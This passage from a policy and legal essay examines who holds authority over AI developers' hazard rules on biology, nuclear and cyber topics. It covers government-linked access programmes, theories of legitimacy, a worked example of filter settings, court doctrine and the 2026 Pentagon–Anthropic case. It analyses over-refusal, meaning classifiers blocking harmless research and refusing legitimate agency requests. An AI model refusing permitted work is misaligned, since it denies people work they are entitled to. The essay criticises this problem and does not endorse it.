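Biologists who needed more than Fable 5 provided had to wait for a trusted access programme. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted accounts to scientists around the world, but those working in biology and chemistry would still be limited to its less capable Opus models. In the same post, Anthropic said it was setting up an access programme for life scientists "in partnership with the US government" and had enrolled the first participants.

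The programme is called the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic gave more details when it launched Fable 5.1 in September. Members can use Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the members as vetted life sciences professionals, but did not explain what would qualify someone, what proof an applicant needed, or how a rejected applicant could object.

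Anthropic did not explain who decides, either. It wrote that it had enrolled the first participants "in partnership with the US government", which could mean that officials helped to design the vetting, checked applicants for security concerns, or approved every participant. The programme belongs at the top of the scale if officials approved participants, but if they only advised on the vetting, it is a case of joint design or perhaps just expert review.

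The US government more clearly selected or approved users in two other cases from 2026, though neither was specifically a biology programme. In June, OpenAI planned to preview GPT-5.6 to partners "approved by the US government" (Fortune, 2026). That same month, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch. Researchers elsewhere, such as a virologist in Jakarta, would have to wait, however good their credentials. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more partners in the US and abroad. It did not say whether it had chosen to start with US organisations itself or the government had asked it to.

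By November, life scientists could apply through the programme for access to the next model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In it, Anthropic described access as open to "vetted organizations" and mentioned no government role in admissions. Officials may have stepped back after the first round or may still have been involved.

### OpenAI's consultations on biology

OpenAI has described its consultations more fully, but it is often unclear which of the experts worked for a government. OpenAI reported in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that specialists in biosecurity, biological weapons and bioterrorism, along with academic researchers, had helped shape its understanding of the threat, its tests and its usage policies. It also named CAISI and AISI as partners, but did not say whether either had commented on what its models should refuse.

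The contribution of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons, is easier to identify. It worked with OpenAI to design an experiment measuring how much an AI model helps with physical laboratory work. Experts and novices would carry out and troubleshoot a harmless procedure as a substitute for a dangerous one. The company can use the results of such an experiment as evidence, but it still makes the hazard judgment itself.

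OpenAI also held a biodefence summit in July 2025 for government researchers and non-governmental organisations. Participants discussed how its models could help with biodefence and, to some extent, how to reduce the risks of dual-use research, according to *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. As described there, the summit counts as general advice.

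OpenAI itself decided how much help with research to give up. It chose to train its models to give the public high-level explanations of dual-use topics such as virology and genetic engineering, but to withhold step-by-step instructions and help with failed experiments. It said this default would "intentionally err on the side of caution". For high-risk launches, a group of internal leaders assesses the safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership, and a committee of the company's board oversees the decisions. No government agency has a vote in the process OpenAI described.

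OpenAI acknowledged in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards could create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. It has since offered two main ways around these safeguards.

One is GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI first limited it to business customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September 2026, according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and keep the model in a secure system open only to approved users. OpenAI runs the review and does not mention any government role in it. Its US-only start makes the similar early stage of Anthropic's programme weaker evidence that officials were choosing the members, because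 a company can start at home for its own reasons.

The other route gives vetted organisations fuller use of OpenAI's ordinary models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* has the more detailed terms. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, and the research must fit their institution's purpose. Approved uses can include vaccine development, clinical work and supervised teaching. Members must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access "in its sole discretion" without a refund, and can change the terms by posting an update. The terms contain no appeal process and no role for a government agency.

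Government bodies are among the users. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes extending GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners with "approved public health and biodefense missions", but does not say who approves the missions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, is examining how AI tools could help develop treatments and other defences against biological threats. An agency that uses a model this way benefits from the access programme but does not necessarily have a say in who else gets access.

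### Cyber rules

On cyber topics, AISI comes closest to supplying criteria through the sets of requests that its staff sort into harmful and harmless "on balance". This sorting requires value judgments as well as facts. For example, if an employee labels a request for a program that demonstrates a software flaw as harmful, they have judged that the danger outweighs the loss to security testers. Developers can still classify such requests differently.

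Anthropic made its most detailed recent change to its cyber rules with Fable 5.1, which it allowed to find flaws in software but not to write programs that exploit them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Fable 5.1 still passed some defensive work to an Opus model, including penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic presented the change as its own improvement, made partly in response to customer feedback, and did not say whether any agency had advised on it.

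## What would give a company's rule public authority?

The NNSA weapons experts who checked the labels on Anthropic's nuclear classifier had knowledge that no company has. A source has *epistemic authority* when its word gives others good reason to believe something, such as that a certain answer would help a bomb-maker. *Practical authority* is the standing to decide what others must do. A weather forecaster has epistemic authority about a storm, while the harbour master who closes the port because of it has practical authority over the ships.

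Government testers can fairly easily add to the epistemic authority behind a hazard rule. It is much less clear whether they can add practical authority, and this matters for the rule's *normative legitimacy*, meaning whether the body that made the rule was entitled to make it. Surveys can measure *perceived legitimacy*, meaning whether people believe the body was entitled, but establishing whether it actually was requires an argument.

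### Does knowing better give anyone the right to decide?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz saw authority as a service to the people under it. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) sets out his two conditions for legitimate authority. Under the *normal justification thesis*, an authority is legitimate only if people would act better on reasons they already have by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. Under the *independence condition*, acting well on the matter must also be more important than deciding for oneself. For example, someone might find a better husband by obeying a wise aunt, but most people think it more important to choose their own.

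A directive that meets both conditions replaces many of the relevant reasons instead of adding one more, because the authority should already have weighed them. An arbitrator's ruling replaces the two parties' arguments in much the same way. Suppose a classifier refuses a virologist's question about growing a virus, and she could get an answer by disguising her work. If the company has authority over her in Raz's sense, she should not do this, even if she is sure her question is harmless. If the company only has the power to refuse, she may still have reasons to respect its terms of service, but she has no duty to defer to its judgment.

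Raz also required an authority to act mainly on reasons that already apply to its subjects. The virologist has a strong reason not to help anyone release a pathogen, but much less reason to care about the company's reputation or the cost of running a better classifier. A rule that mainly protected the company would therefore fail Raz's requirement, and she can't tell whether the company's rule fails it unless the company explains its reasons.

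On this account, a rule can have authority over one person and not another. Raz suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, since she would do no better by following it. The virologist may likewise know more than the people who wrote the classifier's rules. She could still have a reason to accept them, because the classifier can't distinguish her from an impostor and she benefits when it stops impostors. But that is a reason to support the whole system of restrictions, and how strong a reason it is depends on how well the system works, including how many scientists it blocks.

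Raz thought that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, but Placani doubts that they can. They may have no way to compare the value of acting better with the value of deciding for themselves. What counts as acting better may also be too vague. Both problems seem serious for hazard rules, because there is no agreed way to weigh a delayed vaccine against a slightly smaller chance of an attack.

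Other critics think Raz's conditions justify too much. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. He also objects that it fails to rule out a rational and expert dictator. *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats this objection as stronger than the complaint that Raz put no limits on what authorities may command.

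In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) argues against inferring authority from expertise, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" We defer to doctors because they know more, he points out, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund thinks the justification has to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are simply mistaken. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, that would not justify coercing atheists, who can reasonably doubt that he has it.

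A researcher in Nairobi could hardly dispute that NNSA's scientists understand nuclear weapons, but she could reasonably deny that they, or Anthropic's staff, are experts on how much nuclear medicine research is worth giving up.

The economist Bryan Caplan was unconvinced, replying in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006) that an accurate "because I know best" seems a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". *Estlund on Epistocracy* also argues that Estlund has not blocked every argument for rule by experts, although it agrees that greater expertise doesn't necessarily warrant greater political authority. Caplan's reply is most persuasive for questions with a right answer that experts can show they know, such as whether a set of laboratory steps would produce live virus. It is less persuasive when people agree about the facts but disagree about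 what to risk.

In Estlund's view, a decision binds people when it comes from a procedure that tends to get things right and is acceptable to all qualified points of view. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict has moral force even when it is wrong. A jailer may not release a prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake. But if juries decided by tossing a coin, the jailer would have little reason to respect their verdicts. Government testers can help a developer get things right, but their expertise doesn't make the developer's procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view.

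If a customer complains about a refusal, a company can reasonably answer that the customer consented by agreeing to its terms. But that consent doesn't justify the company's rule to people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a vaccine that the refusal delayed or people whom an attack would kill.

The company might also object that it isn't claiming authority over anybody. A virologist is still free to grow cells if a model won't discuss cell culture, and shops often turn customers away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lends the objection some support by distinguishing being justified in issuing and enforcing directives from having the power to impose duties. A company could be justified in running a filter even if nobody has a duty to respect it.

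This objection is strong when one company acts alone and its customers can go elsewhere. It weakens when a government helps write the rule or most companies adopt the same one, because the virologist then faces something much like a regulation without the usual ways to challenge it. A private rule is *quasi-public* when the state's part in it is large enough to call for public standards of justification.

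### Two settings for one filter

The gap between knowing and deciding is easiest to see in the choice of a setting for a single classifier. Suppose a model receives 2 million harmless biology requests and 20 dangerous ones a month, and testers have measured two settings. All the numbers are invented.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked | 19 | 15 |
| Dangerous requests answered | 1 | 5 |
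| Harmless requests blocked | 40,000 (2%) | 4,000 (0.2%) |

Moving from the loose setting to the strict one prevents four dangerous answers and blocks 36,000 more harmless requests, or 9,000 for each dangerous answer prevented. Testers could establish this ratio if the company shared enough data about its traffic, and a developer who disputed a well-measured figure would be factually wrong.

Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on the ratio. Let *D* be the expected harm from one dangerous answer and *C* the average loss from one blocked harmless request. The strict setting is better if 4*D* is greater than 36,000*C*, that is, if *D* is more than 9,000 times *C*.

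If a blocked request wastes £5 of a researcher's time, the strict setting is worth using when a dangerous answer does more than £45,000 of expected harm. For an attack that would cost £10 billion, that means any one dangerous answer has more than about a 1 in 220,000 chance of leading to an attack. If the average loss is instead £500, because a few blocked requests delay a treatment, the threshold rises to £4.5 million, or a chance of about 1 in 2,200.

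If weapons experts put the real chance at 1 in 20,000, the strict setting is right when *C* is £5 and wrong when it is £500. The experts' estimate is essential, but the answer also depends on *C*, which is outside their field. Health economists could narrow the range for *C*. Even people who accepted every estimate might disagree about how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain, or about whether it is fair to make one group bear the losses so that another is safer.

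An economist made a similar argument about drug regulation in Econlib (2016), saying that the US Food and Drug Administration may have expertise in drug safety, but that each person is the expert on her own trade-offs between risks. A commenter replied that he had almost no information about millions of drugs and was happy to delegate much of the decision to the agency. A chatbot user who knows little about pathogens could sensibly delegate for the same reason.

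The comparison is limited because a patient who takes a risky drug mostly endangers herself, while a dangerous answer about a virus endangers people who never asked for it. Letting each user choose her own setting therefore would not work. Someone has to choose for everybody, and the people who will bear the consequences have an interest in who that is.

### How can public authority pass to a private rule?

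Political scientists have studied private rules with public effects in fields such as environmental policy. Green's *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014) distinguishes *delegated* authority, which states give to private actors, from *entrepreneurial* authority, which private actors create by writing their own rules and persuading others to adopt them. Her examples of entrepreneurial authority include the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for measuring emissions. Her *Private Standards in the Climate Regime* examines how the two non-governmental organisations behind the protocol gained regulatory authority without explicit delegation from any state, and why firms adopted their rules.

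Developers write their own hazard rules too, but chatbot users don't adopt them the way firms adopted the Protocol. Green's description fits better when a developer persuades its competitors, as Anthropic hoped to do by sharing its approach to the nuclear classifier. Her chapter *A Theory of Private Authority* calls expertise a key source of legitimacy, and so of people's consent to private rules. This may help explain why developers mention government testers so often. But a company can win people's acceptance this way without being entitled to it.

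The clearest way for a state to give a hazard rule public authority would be *delegation by law*. The legislature would empower developers to decide, for example, who may use a dangerous model, within set limits, and could take that power back. Governments delegated in this way under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which relied on private firms to verify emissions cuts. AISI could not delegate this power because it has no power to bind users.

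A state can also *adopt* a rule a company has already written, for instance by making one developer's biology restrictions the legal minimum for all developers. Green's *Blurred Lines* examines why states recognise private rules on carbon offsets, which are credits for reducing emissions elsewhere. She found that the logic suggested by earlier work, that private authority arises where public rules have gaps, did not hold at the domestic level. Private hazard rules might therefore survive the introduction of public ones and even become part of them. Adoption would give voters someone to hold responsible, but it could also turn a company's early guess about a danger into law.

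*Continuing state control* can exist without a formal grant of power. Officials have it if they can change the rule or veto an exception, and the company expects them to do so when they disagree. Similarly, the Federalist Society explains that private parties can claim the state's exemption from US antitrust law only if they follow a clearly stated state policy and the state actively supervises their conduct. A government that merely leaves a company's rule alone is not supervising it. When OpenAI planned to preview GPT-5.6 to partners "approved by the US government", officials had control over access if they could have rejected a proposed partner.

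*Mere endorsement*, such as a minister praising a company's safeguards or testers reporting that they are hard to defeat, gives the public a reason to believe that the safeguards work, but it doesn't give the company any new right to decide for others.

Much of the testers' work falls between control and endorsement. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes delegation, in which a principal acts through an agent it has empowered, from *orchestration*, in which a government or international body relies on support and persuasion to work through a voluntary intermediary. Abbott and Snidal further divide orchestration into a "directive" kind, which draws on the state's authority, and a "facilitative" kind, which relies on help such as technical advice. AISI's weekly meetings with OpenAI in 2025 were a good example of facilitative orchestration.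 A government that refused to buy from developers with weak safeguards would be closer to the directive kind.

Abbott and Snidal wanted states to do more to direct and, especially, to facilitate private standard-setting, because they thought this would strengthen good private standards and help states reach their own regulatory goals. Their argument supports the view that AISI and CAISI are useful, but it doesn't show that anyone owes deference to the resulting rules. A company that takes part voluntarily can also withdraw, as Anthropic reportedly did when it left AISI out of its pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1.

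The legal scholar Jody Freeman would be suspicious of attempts to sort these rules neatly into public and private. *The Private Role in Public Governance* (Freeman, 2000) describes governance as negotiated relationships in which public and private actors together make, carry out and enforce policy. The nuclear classifier fits this description so well that the question of whose rule it is may have no good answer. It may be more useful to ask what NNSA and Anthropic both owe the people whose conversations it flags.

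Freeman later argued that privatization can extend public duties to private actors. *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization* (2006) describes "publicization", in which private actors commit themselves to traditionally public goals in exchange for lucrative opportunities to provide public services. AI developers receive government contracts and expert advice, and in return a government could require them to give reasons for their hazard rules and to hear appeals. But someone has to insist on those conditions. OpenAI has worked with CAISI for two years, and its terms for biology researchers still include no appeal process.

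Galperin (2024) also recommends that private regimes borrow democratic designs from administrative law, the law that governs public agencies. He doubts this would be enough, because private governance can reduce the public's opportunities to decide for itself. If politicians assume the developers' classifiers have dealt with biological risk, they have less reason to debate how much of that risk a country should accept. Better procedures inside a company would not restore that debate, and might make it seem less necessary.

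### Can good results make a rule legitimate?

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of democratic legitimacy, mainly in his work on the European Union. *Input legitimacy* comes from participation, since people can accept decisions that reflect their own choices. *Output legitimacy* comes from results, when decisions solve problems people share. Users have almost no part in making hazard rules, so anyone defending the rules' legitimacy has to rely mostly on results.

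That defence is strongest for pandemics. An engineered virus could spread to every country, and most of its victims might never have used a chatbot. They can't wait for a worldwide vote on how to protect them, because the conditions for electoral democracy do not exist at the global level (Keohane, 2006, *Accountability in World Politics*). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a biology restriction cuts 1 in 10,000 from the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. It would save an average of 1,000 lives a year. It seems perverse to give up those lives because the company that wrote the restriction lacks a mandate.

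Participation and openness also have greater drawbacks here than in most areas of policy. Public consultations are slow, while AI abilities can change within months. If a company published the exact signs its classifier detects, an attacker could avoid them.

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, makes a more general argument of this kind, that international law and institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from a free and fair agreement. A defender of hazard rules could also borrow Estlund's idea of *normative consent*, which holds that if it would be morally wrong to refuse to accept an authority, that authority binds even a person who refuses. Someone who rejected every limit on help with weapons of mass destruction would probably be wrong in this way, but it doesn't follow that she would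 be wrong to reject a particular company as the one to set the limits.

But even in an emergency, people need a way to judge the results. A year without an engineered pandemic looks the same whether a classifier stopped three attackers or nobody tried. The losses are also hard to see, since nobody can identify a drug that a blocked chemist would have discovered. The company has the best evidence about what its classifier does, but it also has a stake in what people conclude.

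With Fable 5's biology classifier, for example, users could see that the first version diverted many questions, but they couldn't measure how many of those diversions were necessary until Anthropic's own revision eliminated most of them. Accepting a broad filter to release the model earlier may have been a good decision, but the users whose questions were diverted had to take the company's word for it.

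Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane made outside scrutiny part of their standard for global institutions. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), they looked for a middle ground between the views that state consent is enough and that a global institution must be as democratic as a state. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) summarises their standard in three parts: the institution has the ongoing consent of democratic states, it meets substantive criteria such as respecting basic human rights, and outsiders can monitor it and help to revise its goals and procedures. The substantive criteria also require the institution to provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not.

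Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. A company that answers to shareholders should arguably meet one at least as demanding. Developers' hazard rules come closest to meeting the standard on benefits, because neither AISI nor CAISI sets binding limits that could replace them. Cooperation by the UK and the US is some evidence that those two democracies consent, but it is not evidence that Kenya or Indonesia consents. The rules fall furthest short on outside scrutiny, since Anthropic has not published its nuclear indicators or the share of harmless biology requests that it still blocks.

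Good results can therefore justify some restrictions while better institutions don't exist. They support a narrow rule about weapons much more strongly than a broad rule about biology, where the losses are larger and each extra refusal prevents less danger. The argument also weakens the longer a company chooses not to let outsiders check its results.

### Five tests for a hazard rule

Five questions can help apply these ideas to a particular rule. The answers about authorisation and the final say help show how public the rule is, although a court would use its own legal tests to decide whether the rule is an act of the state. The answers about criteria, appeals and outsiders bear more on the rule's legitimacy, and bad answers are harder to excuse when the state is more involved.

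1. Who authorised the rule? A statute would be a clear answer, and so would an order from an official with the power to give it. A voluntary testing agreement would not be. The authorisation also has to cover the decision in question, since permission to examine a model for nuclear risks is not permission to decide which virologists may use it.

2. Who has the final say? The best evidence comes from disagreements, because advice and orders look much alike while everyone agrees. If a company can release a model over the testers' objections, the decision is still the company's, however closely they worked together. If officials can stop the release, the decision is at least partly theirs, even if the company announces it.

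3. Are the criteria public? A company can publish the topics it restricts, its reasons and its error rates while keeping secret the details that would help an attacker. It could also explain how it weighed blocked research against the danger. Without at least that much, a person whose request it blocks can't tell whether the rule rests on reasons that she shares.

4. Can the people affected contest it? They need a way to challenge individual decisions, such as a rejected application for trusted access, and also the rule itself, for example because it covers too much of virology. Someone other than the author of the decision should hear the challenge and be able to change the outcome. An outcry on social media may move a company, but it works best for people with large followings.

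5. Do people outside the authorising state count? A US law could do well on the other four tests for Americans and still leave a virologist in Jakarta with no vote and no appeal. Counting her interests need not mean giving her a vote. The decision-maker could include losses abroad in its calculations and give reasons for any difference in access. With the two filter settings, the strict one blocks 36,000 more harmless requests. If a quarter of these came from the United States, an official who counted only American losses would see 9,000 of them, and would find the strict setting much easier to justify.

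## Would a court treat these rules as acts of the state?

A biologist who thinks a model wrongly refused her question can complain to the company, but she would find it harder to get help from a court, because public bodies have much stricter legal duties than businesses. A ministry has to stay within its powers, treat people fairly and respect their constitutional rights, while a company mostly has to keep its contracts and obey the legislation that covers it. She would therefore need to show that the company's hazard rule was, in law, at least partly an act of the state. On the facts known at the end of 2026, she would probably fail in both Britain and the United States, although fairly small changes in what officials do could alter that.

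### When do British courts treat a private body as public?

In *judicial review*, a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, without making the decision again. AISI is part of a government department, so judges can review what it does. *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987) is the leading case on when judges will also review a private body.

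The Panel policed company takeovers in the City of London. It had no statutory powers and no contract with the firms it supervised. One of the judges, Sir John Donaldson, remarked that it worked "without visible means of legal support". Datafin, which was bidding for a printing company, complained that a rival bidder had broken the Panel's code. The Panel rejected the complaint, and Datafin went to court.

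The Court of Appeal held that it could review the Panel's decision. Until then, judges had mostly asked where a body's power came from. In *Datafin* the court also looked at what the Panel did and how the government used it. Ministers had chosen to rely on the Panel instead of legislating, and a firm that broke the code risked penalties from the Stock Exchange or the trade department. Datafin still lost, because the Panel had done nothing unlawful.

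The Court of Appeal set a limit six years later, in *R v Disciplinary Committee of the Jockey Club, ex parte Aga Khan* (1993), when it refused to review a decision by the Jockey Club, which then governed British horse racing. The club had disqualified the Aga Khan's filly, which had won the 1989 Oaks, after a drug test. Sir Thomas Bingham accepted that the club controlled an important national activity, and that the government would probably have had to create a regulator if the club had not existed. But the government had not made the club part of any system of its own. The club's power over the Aga Khan came from his agreement to race under its rules, and he could sue on that agreement.

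Another route is the Human Rights Act 1998, which binds public authorities, including any person with some "functions of a public nature", except when the particular act is private. Courts have read the phrase cautiously. In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided by three to two that a commercial care home was not performing a public function when it housed a woman whose place the council had arranged and largely paid for. Parliament reversed the result for care homes the following year. A developer seems to have a stronger case for being private than the care home did, because no council pays it to filter biology questions on the council's behalf.

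### When do American courts find state action?

The US Constitution mostly limits governments rather than private parties. A person who claims that a company violated her constitutional rights must therefore show *state action*, meaning that the government is legally responsible for what the company did.

*Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) shows how hard it can be to attribute a private decision to the state. Private nursing homes in New York had decided to move some patients to less intensive care. The state licensed the homes, paid most patients' medical expenses, and adjusted its payments after each decision. The Supreme Court still treated the decisions as private. It held that a government is normally responsible for a private choice only if it coerced the choice, or encouraged it so strongly that the choice must count as the government's own. Approval is not enough. It mattered that doctors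 had made the decisions using professional standards that the state had not written.

Even without coercion, a private body's close ties to the state can make its acts state action. In *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001), a private association that ran school sports had punished a school for breaking its recruiting rules. Public schools made up 84% of its members, state education officials sat on its governing bodies, and its staff could join the state pension scheme. Five of the nine justices held that the association was so entwined with the state that its penalty was state action. In 2007, the Court ruled for the association because the penalty had not violated the school's rights.

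A private body can also become a state actor by doing something that governments have traditionally and exclusively done, such as running elections. Governments have not traditionally screened questions about laboratory work, so this argument would not help the biologist.

### When is informal pressure unlawful?

Even if a court treats a company's rule as private, an official who pushed for it may have broken the law. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. The commission had no power to ban books, but one distributor withdrew the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

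The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped working with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. An official may criticise and persuade, but may not use the threat of government power to punish or suppress speech. Judges look at the official's words and tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences.

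Weeks later, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) showed how difficult such a case is to bring. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. An appeals court upheld an injunction limiting such contacts. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, six to three, because the plaintiffs had not shown *standing* to seek the injunction, and it did not decide whether the officials had gone too far. Standing is the right to bring a claim, and it requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before much of the contact with officials. They might also have continued after an injunction against the officials.

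Developers also have their own reasons to restrict help with biology and cybersecurity, so this problem of proof would arise in most lawsuits about hazard rules.

### Hypothetical 1: a biologist refused under a rule that AISI tested

Suppose AISI tests a model's classifier before release and finds two ways past it, and the developer closes both. After release, a biologist in Leeds asks the model how to rescue a failing virus culture, and the revised classifier blocks her.

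If she sought judicial review of the developer, she would probably lose because, like the Aga Khan, she had agreed to a private organisation's rules. AISI could not penalise the developer for ignoring its findings, and it tested how well the company enforced a policy the company had written. She could try to challenge AISI instead, but AISI did not refuse her. Even if a judge found fault with its report, the classifier would keep working as before.

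More frequent or thorough testing by AISI would not change this answer, but reliance by the government might. If ministers announced that they would not legislate on biological misuse because developers' filters already dealt with it, and regulators then penalised companies that ignored AISI's recommendations, the developer would be in much the same position as the Panel in *Datafin*.

In the United States, with CAISI as the tester, *Blum* would be the obstacle to a claim, because the company wrote the policy and picked the classifier's cut-off, and CAISI at most approved. A case about the nuclear classifier would be harder to predict. The National Nuclear Security Administration supplied the risk indicators and checked the labels, so the company could not argue that the government had no part in setting the standards. It could still argue that it had chosen to build the classifier and that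 the first version only flagged conversations. If the agency had chosen the cut-off and made clear that the company would face consequences for refusing, a user whom the classifier blocked would have a much better claim.

A virologist in Jakarta who received the same refusal could ask for judicial review in England too. A claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which does not depend on nationality, and has three months at most to apply. The Human Rights Act would help her less, because the UK owes human rights duties mainly to people on its territory. One exception is *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights let two people living abroad complain about British surveillance because any interception of their messages would have taken place in Britain. But the virologist's complaint is about a company's refusal, probably sent from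 a server in another country.

### Hypothetical 2: a foreign security firm denied access after a US official objected

Suppose a security firm in Warsaw applies to an American developer's trusted access programme, and the developer's staff approve the application. A US official then calls to say the government would be unhappy if the firm were admitted, and the developer rejects the application.

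The firm has better evidence of causation than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* had, because the developer changed its mind straight after the call. It would lose that advantage if the staff had already had doubts, or if the programme was open only to US organisations, as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind was at first.

It also matters which agency called. CAISI cannot punish a developer, so a judge might treat its objection as advice. The Bureau of Industry and Security can deny export licences, so the same words from one of its officials would sound more like a threat. If the official had mentioned a pending licence, the firm could argue that the official had coerced the developer and that the developer's refusal was therefore state action under *Blum*.

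The firm's location is a bigger problem. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would therefore be of little use to a firm with no American presence. They also might not apply if the official objected to the firm's ownership or security, because both concern the suppression of speech.

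The developer might have a stronger claim, over the pressure on itself. So might the firm's US subsidiary, if it had one and had applied for access, because it could invoke the Constitution in its own right. The firm itself could try the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful decisions by federal agencies. Foreign companies have used this law successfully, as when the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi won an injunction in 2021 against the Pentagon's decision to list it as a military company. But the act generally covers only final agency action, and a phone call that the developer was free to ignore probably doesn't qualify. A written order to exclude the firm would be easier to challenge.

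Even if the firm won in court, it might not get into the programme. A judge could stop the official from interfering, but the developer could still decide that admitting the firm was not worth the trouble.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The main litigation over AI restrictions in 2026 concerned Anthropic's refusal to do what officials wanted. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

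Anthropic won the first case on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin noted that the relevant law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as aimed at covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The company could not access its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

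Judge Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million while the same restrictions were in place. The first recorded mention of a supply-chain risk came after the dispute became public. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

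The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under the other law and ruled for the government, two to one, on 25 September. This law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) held that the department had ample support for finding such a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The judges cited Claude's inability to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons as an example of a built-in restriction.

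The majority did not require bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority's conclusion that the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Anthropic objected that it had no remote off switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department could not keep using old versions forever.

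On this reading, a developer's ordinary influence over its own model can be a national security risk. That influence includes the hazard rules that government testers help to strengthen. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Under the majority's definition, Anthropic's good intentions would not matter.

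Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive and subversive acts. Her argument about consequences is stronger than the majority's, because every developer shapes its model through training, and a definition this wide could fit any model that refuses anything. The majority was reasonably concerned that an army needs to know its tools will work, but the Pentagon could have met that concern by changing suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the hearing in May.

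The two rulings conflict more on free speech than on the statutes. Only one of the two laws requires an adversary, and MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the appeals court the designations were "distinct agency actions". On free speech, however, the appeals court held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Judge Lin held that the government had punished it for speaking out.

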